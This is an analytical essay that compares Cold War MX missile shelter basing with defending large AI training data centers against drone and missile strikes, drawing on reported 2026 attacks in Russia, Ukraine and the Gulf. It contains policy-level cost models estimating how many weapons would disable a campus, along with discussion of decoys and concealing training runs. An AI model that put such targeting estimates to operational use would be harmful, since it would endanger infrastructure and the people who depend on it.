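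Yandex used its three supercomputers to train YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. The most powerful of them ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since slipped to 101st. The drone maker Fire Point claims that all three became unavailable after the Vladimir strike, according to UNN's *After "Yandex" — "Sberbank*. They may be unavailable only because their buildings have no power, and Yandex has not said whether any of them was damaged. If the fire at Sasovo destroyed the Nvidia A100 chips there, sanctions would make them very hard to replace.

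Ukrainian strikes in October also affected facilities linked to the internet company VK and to Russia's tax service. Russian companies then had trouble finding anywhere to move. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reported that about 90% of the country's cloud capacity was already in use and that Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of spare data center capacity. Some firms looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if a government commission asks for it.

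Russian laws requiring companies to keep certain data in the country limit how far they can copy MiroHost's approach (Mint, 2026). The exchange of strikes has continued. On the night of December 2, Russian drones hit a data center in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The extent of the damage was unclear when CNews reported the strike.

### The UAE's reported redesign

Iran has also threatened a site that would be large enough to train advanced AI models. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of where the builders were supposedly working. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus led by G42. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. The cluster's location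 had not been public until then.

On September 11 Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its whole AI data center plan, which had originally put everything on about 26 square kilometers of desert. Four Reuters sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers spread across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The designers were also adding air defenses and jamming equipment. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

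Reuters attributed all of this to six unnamed people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. It could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan or how the changes would affect costs and schedules. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, because G42 could build the first gigawatt on schedule while the UAE government redraws the other four.

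Spreading the campus across the UAE would give Iran more aim points, but all of them would be in a country that Iranian drones and missiles have already hit. The mountains under consideration, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, are near the Strait of Hormuz and Iran. Dispersal would at least move most of the computing away from the air base. A site's surroundings mattered in several of the 2026 cases. The first damage in Bahrain came from a strike nearby, debris from an interception overhead fell on Oracle's building, and Yandex shared its grounds in Sasovo with an arms supplier.

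### How far the cases apply to training campuses

The attacks are good evidence that an enemy can stop a large data center without destroying it. They also suggest that copies protected data when they were kept where the attacker would not or could not strike. MiroHost's spare capacity was in three NATO countries, which Russia could not have hit without widening the war. The backup zones that AWS and Yandex offered inside the same region were much easier targets, and customers' safety there depended on how soon the next drone came. AWS customers in Bahrain had about a month between the first and second strikes, while Yandex customers had three days between the loss of Sasovo and the loss of Vladimir.

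MX planners compared the number of shelters with the number of warheads the Soviet Union could fire in one attack. Iran, Russia and Ukraine could instead hit a few sites, see what stopped working and strike again weeks later. Under that kind of attack, an extra site mainly delays the loss of computing capacity, and a repaired site may be hit again.

The sites attacked in these wars were much smaller than those AI companies use for their largest training runs. The Kaluga campus has a capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, about a twentieth of Colossus 2's. The Balakovo center may eventually draw 82 megawatts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* concludes that the strikes on Yandex will barely affect the global AI race, because Russia is far behind. Most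 of the other sites hosted ordinary websites, databases and business software.

Thousands of cloud customers can each move a modest amount of work to whatever space they find, while an AI developer has to find one replacement cluster. A developer would therefore probably find it harder to resume a large training run elsewhere than the quick recovery of most AWS customers suggests. But a developer with a safe checkpoint could wait weeks and lose only time, whereas a bank has to be back online the same day. None of these attacks is known to have interrupted a frontier training run, so neither guess has been tested.

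None of the sites was in the United States or China, where most of the largest training campuses are. Vogt and Kollars think that being inside those countries protects a site from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks, though sabotage and cyberattacks remain possible. That protection comes mainly from the threat of retaliation, since distance is no longer much of a barrier. Drones reached Balakovo, which is 650 to 700 kilometers from Ukraine's border according to tv3.lt's *Dronai smogė Rusijos technologijų pasididžiavimui*. Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they struck, so their attacks are weak evidence about whether a government at peace would sabotage a rival's training campus, which is the threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction depends on.

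## The cost of adding sites against the cost of adding strikes

Dispersal works only if the defender can afford to keep adding sites as the attacker adds weapons. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of adding one more unit of protection divided by the attacker's cost of canceling it. A ratio below one favors the defender. If a new shelter costs $3 million and the warhead needed to destroy it costs $8 million, the ratio is about 0.4, and an attacker with a similar budget will run out of money first.

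### How many warheads one hidden missile costs

Suppose M missiles hide among S shelters, and the attacker fires W warheads, each at a different shelter. Each warhead has a probability p of arriving, exploding and destroying its shelter. On average, the attack destroys pW shelters, which is a share pW/S of the total. The attacker doesn't know which shelters hold missiles, so it can expect to destroy the same share of the missiles. The expected number of survivors is therefore:

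M × (1 − pW/S), as long as W is no larger than S

President Carter's plan had 200 missiles in 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters per missile. OTA assumed that a warhead had a 0.85 chance of destroying the shelter it targeted, so the Soviet Union would have needed about 27 warheads (23/0.85) for each missile it destroyed. The Air Force had sized the system for an attack of about 3,000 warheads, which would leave 89 missiles. An attack with one warhead for every shelter would leave 30.

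An attacker with more warheads than shelters could begin a second round. It would not know which shelters the first round had missed, so it would have to aim at all of them again, although only 15% would still be standing. Destroying one more missile would then take about 180 warheads, but few missiles would be left to protect by that stage. An attack with 7,000 warheads, the top of OTA's range for 1990, would leave about 17 of the 200 missiles.

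OTA's larger system kept the ratio of 23 shelters per missile. With 360 missiles in 8,250 shelters, an attack with 7,000 warheads would destroy 72% of the force and leave 100 missiles. To keep 100 missiles after an attack with 12,000 warheads in 1995, the United States would need 550 missiles in 12,500 shelters.

Two warheads aimed at a silo could destroy an MX missile carrying ten, which made silos attractive targets. Hiding the missiles among shelters reversed this advantage, because the attacker would use 27 warheads to destroy the same ten.

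### The price of a shelter and the price of a warhead

Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, estimated the cost of adding shelters and the cost of adding warheads to attack them for the Congressional Budget Office. They assumed that the United States wanted 1,000 warheads, or 100 MX missiles, to survive an attack. In their base case, the Soviet Union had 5,928 warheads on its multiple-warhead ICBMs and aimed 1,488 of them at the remaining American silos. The other 4,440 would destroy about 3,700 shelters. If the United States built 5,500 shelters, about a third would survive, along with about 100 of the 310 missiles hidden in them. Building this system and running it for 12.5 years would cost $34.7 billion in 1980 dollars.

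OTA also found that a half-built system would protect very little, because the first 2,500 shelters would save only about 150 warheads. A system that saved 500 warheads would cost $30.9 billion, and one that saved 2,000 would cost $40.7 billion, so saving four times as many would cost about a third more. Soule and Davison concluded that Congress could not trim the program without defeating its purpose.

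Each extra Soviet warhead raised the cost by a fairly steady amount. To keep the surviving share at one third, the number of shelters has to grow in proportion to the number of warheads, so each new warhead requires 5,500/4,440, or 1.24, more shelters. At $2.6 million per shelter, that comes to $3.2 million per warhead. Soule and Davison calculated about $3 million using the cheapest mix of extra shelters and extra missiles.

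The Soviet cost comes from a 1974 estimate by Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that 1,000 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each would cost about $47 billion in 1980 dollars. That is nearly $8 million per warhead, including its share of the missile, and results in a cost-exchange ratio of just under 0.4. The Soviet cost is the less reliable half of the comparison because it is an old American guess at what Soviet missiles would cost in dollars.

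Later estimates put the cost of the shelters somewhat higher. OTA priced the 8,250-shelter system at $62.4 billion and the 12,500-shelter system at $82.6 billion, including ten years of operation. The larger system would have to absorb 5,000 more warheads, so the United States would spend about $4 million to absorb each one. In 1981 CBO used an Air Force cost model to estimate that the cheapest systems for the same two threats would cost $49 billion and $66 billion without operating costs, or $3.4 million per extra warhead. If a Soviet warhead really cost $8 million, the ratio of American to Soviet cost would be about 0.5 on OTA's figures and slightly lower on CBO's.

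None of these totals is complete. OTA left out the cost of helping nearby towns cope with the construction boom, which it thought could reach several billion dollars, and of irrigating damaged land, which could add several billion more. Because of inflation, Congress would also have had to appropriate much more over the years than the constant-dollar estimates. The Air Force's figure of about $33 billion became at least $56 billion with inflation, according to *The MX Weapon System* (1980), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

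### Why the shelters needed a limit on warheads

The Soviet Union could add warheads by building more missiles, at up to $8 million per warhead, or by fractionation, which meant replacing the warheads on its existing missiles with a larger number of smaller ones. The SS-18 had flown with up to ten warheads, but by one estimate it could carry about 25 of the size used on the American Minuteman III. The Soviet Union would still have to develop, test and produce the smaller warheads, but it would not have to buy new missiles.

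The proposed SALT II treaty would have limited both methods. Each side could have no more than 820 launchers for multiple-warhead ICBMs, and could not test an existing missile with more warheads than it had already carried. Each could develop one new type of ICBM with up to ten warheads. Soule and Davison calculated the cheapest American system that would save 1,000 warheads under different limits:

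| Soviet multiple-warhead ICBMs | Soviet warheads | American shelters | MX missiles | Cost (billions of 1980 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550, a limit Carter proposed in 1977 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 250 | 26.6 |
| 820, with no increase in warheads per missile | 5,928 | 5,500 | 310 | 34.7 |
| 820, with the most warheads SALT II allowed | 8,200 | 7,700 | 360 | 41.2 |
| 1,400, with no increase in warheads per missile | 9,100 | 8,900 | 380 | 44.6 |
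| 820, with many small warheads on each | 15,000 | 13,800 | 420 | 47.8 |
| 1,400, with many small warheads on each | 23,000 | 21,000 | 520 | 62.5 |

The treaty's limits were therefore worth up to $21 billion to the shelter program, the difference between $41.2 billion and $62.5 billion. They also helped keep the cost-exchange ratio low by ruling out smaller warheads, which were the cheaper kind to add. Smaller warheads would let the United States place shelters 4,000 feet apart instead of 7,000, which would cut the price of each shelter to $1.8 million. Each small Soviet warhead would then add between $1.4 million and $1.8 million to American costs. Soule and Davison gave no price for a small Soviet warhead, so the ratio in this case is uncertain. The Air Force, which wanted to build the shelters, believed that the Soviet Union would still have to spend more than the United States.

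The Senate never ratified SALT II, which would have expired at the end of 1985, about five years before the last shelter would have been ready. In a 1980 report, GAO listed whether the system could survive without an arms-control agreement among the program's main uncertainties. The lack of a ratified treaty may be why the Townes panel expected in 1981 that the United States would have to outspend the Soviet Union.

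The treaty also did not limit how many missiles a country could keep in storage. A 1979 newspaper report put the Soviet stockpile outside silos at 1,000 missiles, some of them old single-warhead types. If the Soviet Union could launch 100 extra ten-warhead missiles, the number of American warheads surviving in the base case would fall from 1,000 to about 500. Doubling the number of shelters to guard against this would cost another $10 billion to $14 billion.

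The Soviet Union might have kept competing even if adding sites cost less than adding strikes. Soule and Davison pointed out that it had probably spent more on air defenses than the United States had spent on getting its bombers past them. OTA noted that a country with enough small warheads might accept a poor trade if the attack destroyed the entire American ICBM force.

### Doubling the price with missile defense

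The Army offered a cheaper way to meet a larger threat. Its Low Altitude Defense System (LoADS) would hide one defense unit, with a radar and nuclear-armed interceptors, in each cluster of 23 shelters. During an attack, the unit would break through the roof of its shelter and shoot down the first warhead heading for the missile. The Soviet Union would then need two warheads to destroy the missile's shelter and, not knowing which one it was, would have to aim two at every shelter in the cluster. Destroying one missile would take 46 warheads instead of 23, even if every Soviet warhead worked.

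Soule and Davison used a small example to show the advantage of defending only the shelters that hold missiles. Two missiles hide among 40 shelters, and the Soviet Union has 20 perfectly reliable warheads, so on average one missile survives. If the Soviet Union adds 20 warheads, the United States can restore the balance by building 40 more shelters or by adding two interceptors that each work half the time. Two interceptors are enough because they need to engage only the two warheads headed for shelters that hold missiles.

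The Army estimated that LoADS would cost $8.6 billion for all 200 clusters, including ten years of operation. That is $43 million per cluster, or about $1.9 million for each additional warhead the Soviet Union would need, roughly half what OTA's figures imply for extra shelters. CBO found a smaller saving for a complete system built against the 1990 threat. With 225 defense units, the cheapest system needed 5,370 shelters instead of 8,570 and cost $44 billion, about 10% less. LoADS would lose its advantage over more missiles and shelters only if its cost rose by 167% while the MX's stayed the same, according to GAO's *Potential of LoAD Ballistic Missile Defense System for Protecting the MX Missile*.

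OTA also thought LoADS would meet its goal even if interceptions failed almost as often as they succeeded. But it had the weakness that Townes pointed out, since it depended on keeping the defense unit hidden. If the Soviet Union found a unit, the unit would use up its interceptors defending itself, and destroying a missile would then take only a few more warheads than with no defense. The Soviet Union could also fire a first wave, see where the units emerged and aim a second wave accordingly, though it would risk an American launch between the waves. The unit also had to keep working while nuclear weapons exploded about a mile away, which no equipment that complex had ever had to do.

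GAO criticized the Army for designing LoADS against a milder threat than some intelligence assessments projected. It noted that the government had shut down the Army's earlier Safeguard system after spending more than $7 billion, partly because it might not work against a growing Soviet force. The shelters depended on one arms-control agreement, and LoADS, the cheapest way to reinforce them, would require changing another, the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. That change would also let the Soviet Union build defenses of its own, and the United States might then need more surviving missiles to get through them.

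### Pricing an attack on computing sites

The same approach works for AI training, but a computing site can be partly useful, so survival here means that enough computing capacity remains to continue the training run. One developer may accept half speed, while another may need full capacity to finish on time. The amount that must survive greatly affects the cost, as it did for missiles. Soule and Davison studied hiding 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying a total of 1,650 warheads. Saving 500 warheads would cost $19.6 billion and saving 1,000 would cost $30.9 billion, but saving 1,500 would cost $109 billion, because 91% of the force would have to survive.

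Suppose each weapon has a probability q of getting past the defenses and doing enough damage to shut down the site. If the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n. For example, q is 10% if the defenses stop seven out of eight weapons and four out of five of the rest hit something vital. The attacker would then need 22 weapons for a 90% chance of shutting down the site.

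The 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster is a $30 billion project, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, which gives no breakdown of the figure. This example uses that figure as the price of the target and assumes that capacity costs the same per megawatt at any size. It also assumes that each separate site after the first adds $500 million for its own power connection, cooling, fiber and staff, that an attack drone costs $50,000, and that a cruise missile costs $2 million. The $500 million and the weapon prices are round numbers for illustration, not reported prices.

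| Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons for a 90% chance of stopping a site | Cost with drones | Cost with cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | $0.2 million | $8 million |
| 30% | 7 | $0.35 million | $14 million |
| 10% | 22 | $1.1 million | $44 million |
| 5% | 45 | $2.3 million | $90 million |
| 1% | 230 | $11.5 million | $460 million |

At 10%, an attacker could probably stop a $30 billion campus with $44 million worth of cruise missiles. By contrast, destroying one MX missile in its shelters would take 27 warheads at $8 million each, or $216 million, almost exactly the $217 million per missile that OTA estimated Carter's system would cost.

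Now suppose the developer spreads the work over N equal sites and wants a full gigawatt left after losing h of them. The remaining N − h sites must supply the gigawatt, so the developer has to build N/(N − h) gigawatts in all. The total cost in billions of dollars is:

30 × N/(N − h) + 0.5 × (N − 1)

More sites mean less spare capacity but more fixed costs. The cheapest combinations are:

| Sites the run can lose | Sites to build | Total capacity (megawatts) | Cost (billions of dollars) |
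|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 1,125 | 37.8 |
| 2 | 13 | 1,182 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,231 | 44.4 |

Being able to survive a first loss costs $7.8 billion, and surviving a third costs another $3 billion. An attacker could cancel out that last $3 billion with one more salvo, which would cost $44 million with cruise missiles or $1.1 million with drones. The cost-exchange ratio is about 70 for cruise missiles and 2,700 for drones.

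The result changes a lot with the assumptions. A developer willing to continue at half capacity needs no spare chips, only two more sites for each additional loss it wants to survive:

| Assumptions | Developer's cost to survive one more loss | Ratio against cruise missiles | Ratio against drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capacity needed, $500 million per extra site, 10% chance per weapon | $3.0 billion | 70 | 2,700 |
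| Half capacity needed | $1.0 billion | 23 | 900 |
| Half capacity needed, $100 million per extra site | $0.2 billion | 4.5 | 180 |
| The same, with a 1% chance per weapon | $0.2 billion | 0.4 | 17 |

The developer comes out ahead in only one of these eight results, which requires a tolerant training run, cheap extra sites, expensive enemy weapons and very good defenses. The calculation leaves out the cost of those defenses, and it assumes that the sites can share one training run without losing efficiency and that the run can continue when any of them drops out. Doubling the price of a cruise missile or halving the price of a campus would not change the outcome in the first two rows.

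The assumption that most favors the attacker is that one successful weapon stops a site. If it took three hits, and each weapon had a 10% chance of hitting, the attacker would need 52 weapons instead of 22, raising the cost to $104 million with cruise missiles or $2.6 million with drones. The UAE's planners may be trying to increase the number of hits needed. According to Reuters, the likely changes to the UAE campus include backup power and cooling systems.

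### Empty shelters and full sites

The main reason for the difference is that an added shelter cost only $2.6 million and 22 of every 23 held a decoy, so most of the attacker's warheads would have destroyed shelters with no missile inside. An added AI site is full of chips. In the 16-site plan, each site would hold about $2.3 billion worth of capacity, so every successful salvo would destroy something valuable. A developer could copy the shelter plan more closely by building cheap, empty data halls that looked occupied, if an enemy could not tell the difference.

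Spreading also limits the damage from a single attack, a benefit the cost-exchange ratio does not measure. Twenty-two cruise missiles can shut down a gigawatt at one campus but only 77 megawatts at one of 16 sites. This benefit matters a great deal if the attacker has few weapons or is willing to strike only once. The ratio is a better guide to a long contest in which both sides can keep buying sites and weapons.

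Developers cannot always add sites as quickly as an attacker can add weapons. The United States has only two plants that can make the large transformers the most important data centers need, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

### Air defense of data centers

Defending a data center is much harder than defending a hidden missile with LoADS, which could ignore warheads heading for empty shelters. A campus's air defense has to deal with every weapon aimed at it, so OTA's analysis of defending fixed silos is a closer comparison. If eight warheads approach a silo and the defense stops each one 85% of the time, it stops all eight only 27% of the time. At 65%, that falls to 3%. A drone does far less damage than a nuclear warhead, so a campus may survive a few interception failures that would have been fatal to a silo.

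If an interceptor costs $1 million (also an assumed price) and the defender fires one at each incoming weapon, stopping 22 cruise missiles would cost $22 million, half of what the attacker paid for them. Stopping 22 drones would cost the same, but the attacker would have paid only $1.1 million for them. Jamming has no such cost per shot, which may be one reason the UAE's planners want it alongside interceptors.

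Dispersal makes air defense more expensive, because the attacker can choose which site to strike. With 16 sites too far apart to share a defense, each would need its own 22 interceptors, for a total of $352 million. The attacker could still send all its weapons to one site, where 44 drones costing $2.2 million would outnumber the interceptors. Buying the interceptors could still be sensible insurance, because they would cost less than 1% as much as the 16 sites, even though the attacker could add drones for less than the defender would spend to match them.

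### Limits that the prices leave out

MX planners could hope that a treaty would cap the number of Soviet warheads. No treaty limits how many drones or conventional cruise missiles a country may build, so a developer has to base its number of sites on an estimate of the attacker's stocks and production, which can grow during a war. Attacking the MX shelters would also have used up much of the Soviet ICBM force, even if no MX survived, leaving fewer warheads for American cities and air bases. A country that fires 22 long-range cruise missiles at a data center also has fewer left for other targets, but if it uses drones instead, it may be able to replace them within weeks.

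An attacker considering sites in the United States or China would probably care far more about the threat of retaliation than about the price of weapons, and that threat cannot sensibly be converted to dollars and added to the attacker's side of the ratio. The ratio therefore applies much better to the Gulf and Ukraine than to a contest between nuclear powers.

Extra sites and air defenses may still help there, for a reason OTA gave in discussing "threshold defense." Such a defense aims to force an enemy to attack on a scale that would be a major provocation and invite a major response, though it does not guarantee that the target will survive. An attacker might hope to pass off one drone over an undefended campus as an accident or the work of criminals, but sending hundreds of weapons against 16 defended sites would be an unmistakable act of war. Threshold defense would not help much against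 sabotage or hacking, where an attacker might disable several sites through the same software without firing anything.

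## Hiding the real target among empty ones

A new MX shelter cost about a third as much as the Soviet warhead needed to destroy it, but this favored the United States only while the Soviet Union did not know which shelters held missiles. Keeping that secret was one of the hardest parts of the plan. Hiding an AI training run poses a similar problem, except that an empty data center costs far more than an empty shelter.

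### The racetrack

In the 1979 design, each of the 200 missiles had its own loop of road with 23 shelters on short spurs. The closed loops gave the plan its nickname, the "racetrack". Each missile rode on a transporter-erector-launcher, a truck that could carry, raise and fire it. The loaded truck weighed 335 tons and had 24 tires, according to Time's *Or, how the Pentagon plans to protect its nuclear missiles*.

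The deception depended on making every stop look the same. A second truck, the shield vehicle, straddled and completely covered the launcher. At each shelter, the crew could leave the missile, pick it up, or wait for as long as a delivery would take. After dropping off the missile, the 210-foot shield would still visit all 23 shelters, as The New York Review of Books described. Satellite images would therefore show 23 identical visits. OTA estimated that a full round would take about 12 hours.

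The loop also let a launcher "dash" to another shelter, driving itself uncovered and without a crew, if the Air Force detected an attack by Soviet ICBMs and there was time before the warheads arrived. OTA pointed out that the launcher could withstand only 5 to 10 psi of blast pressure on the road, so a submarine-launched warhead exploding a mile or two away could destroy it. The dash was meant for cases where the launcher's location had leaked, but it was also most dangerous then, because the Soviet Union would know where the launcher would start.

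The decoys were a bigger problem because a shelter big enough for the launcher left too little room for a convincing imitation. Every decoy the Air Force studied was a poor match. One design used two long rods that fitted around the inside of the shelter. When moved, the rods would have vibrated differently from a real launcher, and instruments could have detected the difference.

According to GAO, the Pentagon changed the design in April and May 1980 by separating the launcher from the truck, adding decoys to the production plan, dropping the dash between shelters and replacing the loops with straight roads. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Race track' for MX is scratched* reported that the aim was to save money and land. Senator Jake Garn of Utah had favored a grid of parallel roads, although it would need nearly as much land as the loops.

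In the new version, the truck backed up to a shelter. It had room for both a missile and a decoy, on separate sets of rollers, and an elevator inside let the crew swap them out of sight. Moving all 200 missiles to new shelters would take about nine hours, including six minutes at every shelter whether or not the truck left anything there. GAO put the price at about $8 million per truck, or $1.6 billion for 204, and warned that the cost could change as engineers worked out how to make a truck with a missile look like a truck with a decoy.

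### Making empty shelters look full

The Air Force called this work preservation of location uncertainty (PLU). Its main tool was the mass simulator, a reinforced concrete decoy that was 155 feet long and weighed 500,000 pounds, the same as the missile and its launcher together. Each cluster would have 22 decoys, for a total of 4,400.

Weight was only one of the clues, or signatures, that might give a missile away. OTA listed ten kinds, including these:

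| Signature | What an observer might detect | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Ground vibrations from the moving truck, which travel for miles | A decoy of the same weight |
| Heat | The 10 to 20 kilowatts of power that a shelter uses | Insulation, and dummy electrical loads in empty shelters |
| Sound | Cooling fans and loading | Recordings played at empty shelters |
| Magnetism | The large amount of metal in the launcher | Magnetic metal inside the decoy |
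| Radio and electrical signals | Messages to the missile, or surges on the power line | Buried cable and dummy loads |
| Vehicle behavior | Bulging tires, exhaust smoke, swaying on corners | A decoy that vibrates like the missile |
| Chemicals | Vapor from propellant and coolant | Imitation vapor |
| Radiation | Gamma rays and neutrons from the warheads | Shielding |

Engineers preferred to eliminate a signature, for example by using nonmagnetic material. If they could not, they tried to shield it, mask it with noise or copy it in the decoy. They could also vary the decoys at random so that no single reading identified the real missile.

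The Air Force planned to fence off only 2.5 acres around each shelter and leave the land beyond open to the public. A missile's magnetic signature is more than a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles, so a decoy that had to fool someone at the fence needed its metal in nearly the right places as well as in the right amount. Mining companies already used instruments that could detect the kinds of signatures a missile gives off, so a spy could pose as a prospector. GAO found that existing law might not let guards search for hidden sensors or seize them. The Air Force was considering asking Congress to make the use of such sensors a felony.

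The crews could also reveal which shelter held a missile, so they would have to do the same things, in the same time and with the same equipment, at every shelter. OTA warned that a driver who knew he was delivering a real missile might show it in his manner or in conversation with colleagues. Someone who collected enough individually harmless observations might also find a pattern in them.

OTA concluded that PLU amounted to a new technology. Its staff knew of no physical reason it could not work, but nobody had tried anything like it on this scale. Experience with hiding submarines helped little, because a spy could get much closer to a shelter and the Navy did not have to make submarines indistinguishable from decoys. A single signature the designers had missed could expose the whole force, and the United States might never learn that the Soviet Union had found it. The Air Force planned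 full-scale tests from late 1982 through 1983, but Reagan dropped the shelters in October 1981.

### What a leak would cost

If each warhead had a 0.85 chance of destroying the shelter it targeted, 200 warheads aimed at 200 known missile locations would destroy 170 missiles. If the Soviet Union did not know which shelters held missiles, destroying 170 would take 4,600 warheads, one for every shelter. Knowing all the locations would therefore reduce the number of warheads needed by 4,400.

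Partial leaks would matter less, but the damage would grow quickly. Suppose the Soviet Union attacks with 3,000 warheads, the threat for which the Air Force sized the system. It aims two at each shelter known to hold a missile and spreads the rest evenly over the shelters that might hold one:

| What the Soviet Union knows | Missiles surviving, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89 |
| The location of 10 missiles | 80 |
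| The location of 50 missiles | 44 |
| Which half of each cluster holds the missile | 22 |
| The location of every missile | 4 or 5 |

The second row supports OTA's judgment that losing track of a few missiles would not be a catastrophe. The fourth row is more worrying, because a spy could get that information with little equipment. The later design put each cluster along a roughly straight road. If the truck's disguise failed, one sensor hidden in the road at the midpoint would show which way the missile had gone. The Soviet Union would need about 200 sensors, one per cluster, while watching the shelters at close range would take thousands, in places that guards would probably sweep often. A signature visible from a satellite would be worst of all, since guards could do nothing about it.

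Moving the missiles could restore secrecy after some leaks. If spies had needed months to find them, a nine-hour shuffle would make that work useless, but shuffling would not help if the Soviet Union had an instrument that could find them again within hours.

### What outsiders can see of a data center

The MX plan had to hide mostly faint signatures, while a large training site has very strong ones. Satellite images show cleared land and rising walls long before a site opens. A gigawatt campus needs high-voltage lines, a substation and a large cooling plant, all outdoors. Local authorities publish building permits, and in the United States air-quality permits often list a site's backup generators or gas turbines. Chip deliveries are harder to follow because racks arrive in ordinary trucks, but sales figures, export records and company announcements narrow the possibilities.

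Research groups such as Epoch AI combine these clues to estimate a site's capacity. Cooling equipment is especially useful because it must remove about as much heat as the computers draw in power. Suppose an image shows 100 chillers, the machines that cool the water circulating through the halls, and each can remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. If a fifth are spares, the other 80 can remove 120 megawatts, so the computers probably draw no more than about that much. Infrared images can help show whether the chillers are running.

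Estimating how many chips are inside is harder. According to Epoch AI's figures for the five largest sites, Stargate Abilene uses about 0.8 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has different chips, uses nearly 1.3. Someone who knew only that a site drew a gigawatt could not tell whether it held the equivalent of 800,000 H100s or 1.2 million.

It is harder still to tell what the chips are doing. A site that trains a model looks much like one that runs finished models for customers, and many sites do both. But thousands of chips working on the same training step tend to start and pause together, which makes the site's power use rise and fall sharply. A utility, or anyone with access to its data, might notice. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries or filler work for idle chips, which would serve the same purpose as the dummy loads in the empty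 MX shelters.

### The price of a convincing decoy

All 4,400 empty MX shelters together would have needed 44 to 88 megawatts to imitate the full ones, about the capacity of one of the Russian data centers that Ukraine struck in 2026. A single decoy for a gigawatt campus would need up to a gigawatt, though about 700 megawatts could be enough, since the usual margin of error for outside estimates of its power is a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

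Building a decoy would cost more than powering it for a year. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of continuous power costs about $530 million a year. The decoy also needs a substation, a cooling plant and buildings of the right size. If these make up a third of the $30 billion assumed for a real campus, a decoy without chips costs $10 billion. Copying the MX ratio of 22 decoys to one real target would cost $220 billion to build and take 22 gigawatts of power.

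Even one decoy would be a poor bargain against the weapons used in 2026. An attacker who wanted to be sure of hitting the real campus would have to pay for a second salvo, about $44 million with cruise missiles on the earlier assumptions. The decoy would cost the defender more than 200 times as much, and even at a tenth of its assumed price it would cost more than the salvo. A second real campus would cost three times as much as the decoy, but it would also provide computing capacity.

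The strongest argument against purpose-built decoys is probably that they would waste large power connections and transformers, which are scarce and take longer to get than the other parts of a data center. A decoy good enough to fool a satellite would need most of what a real data center needs, and a company that had secured a gigawatt for one could fill it with chips or rent it out instead.

A decoy would also have to work for longer than an MX shelter, because the attackers of 2026 could see the results of one strike before launching the next. If a hit on a cloud site knocks out banks, the attacker learns at once that the site was real. Stopping a training run, however, may cause no outage that the public notices, so an attacker might not be able to tell whether the training site it hit was real or fake.

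### Cheaper substitutes

Ordinary cloud sites are the obvious candidates for decoys, because they already exist and customers pay for them. But many do not look much like training sites, because ordinary servers draw far less power than AI racks, so a cloud building of the same size has a much smaller substation and cooling plant. Sites that run finished AI models are better cover because they use similar chips. However, an attacker is more likely to hit a convincing decoy by mistake, which would harm the people who depend on it. The strikes on AWS in March 2026 disrupted banks and payment companies even though no one had tried to use those sites as decoys. If a government treated training as a military activity, hiding it among civilian services would also be hard to reconcile with the laws of war, which require governments to keep military targets away from civilians as far as feasible.

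An unfinished shell costs much less. It has walls, a roof and perhaps some of the outdoor equipment, and it looks like the many sites that companies really are building. In October, Ukraine struck Sberbank's unfinished center at Balakovo. The strike shows that an attacker may spend weapons on a building that is not yet operating. It does not prove that shells work as decoys, because Ukraine may have known that the building was unfinished and attacked it for what it would become.

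An attacker who checks the images every month will see that a shell's chillers never arrive or never run. A shell can therefore hide when a site will start work for perhaps a year or so, but it cannot pass for a working site. It may be more valuable as spare space, because a company that loses a campus could install replacement chips in a finished shell that already had power. Russian firms looking for somewhere to move after the strikes had little such space.

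The remaining substitute is to hide the training run instead of the building. Suppose a developer has four sites, each large enough to train its next model. It trains the model at one and uses the other three to serve customers or run experiments. An attacker can see all four sites but does not know which one has the run, so a successful strike on one site has a one-in-four chance of stopping it. To be sure, the attacker would need a salvo against each site. The developer gets this protection without building any empty halls.

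The training run can also move between sites much more easily than an MX missile could, because the operator can copy a checkpoint and leave the chips in place. Moving the chips would be slow and costly, since a gigawatt site holds about 10,000 racks of 100 kilowatts each, all connected to power, cooling and cables. Copying a 20-terabyte checkpoint, a plausible size for a very large model, would take about 27 minutes over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, compared with nine hours to shuffle the missiles. The two sites would then swap jobs, which takes longer than the copying, especially if their chips are of different types.

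This is not fully equivalent to the shelters because few developers have several sites of the right size. The five largest sites belong to five different companies, so an attacker looking for one company's biggest run may have only one or two places to consider. Renting from several owners would give the attacker more places to consider, but more people would know where the run is.

The other limit is that all four sites, unlike the empty MX shelters, are full of chips, so an attacker who picks the wrong one still destroys a quarter of the developer's capacity. Hiding the run therefore helps against an attacker who wants to stop a particular model at a particular time, perhaps with a single limited strike, but not against one who wants to reduce a rival's computing capacity.

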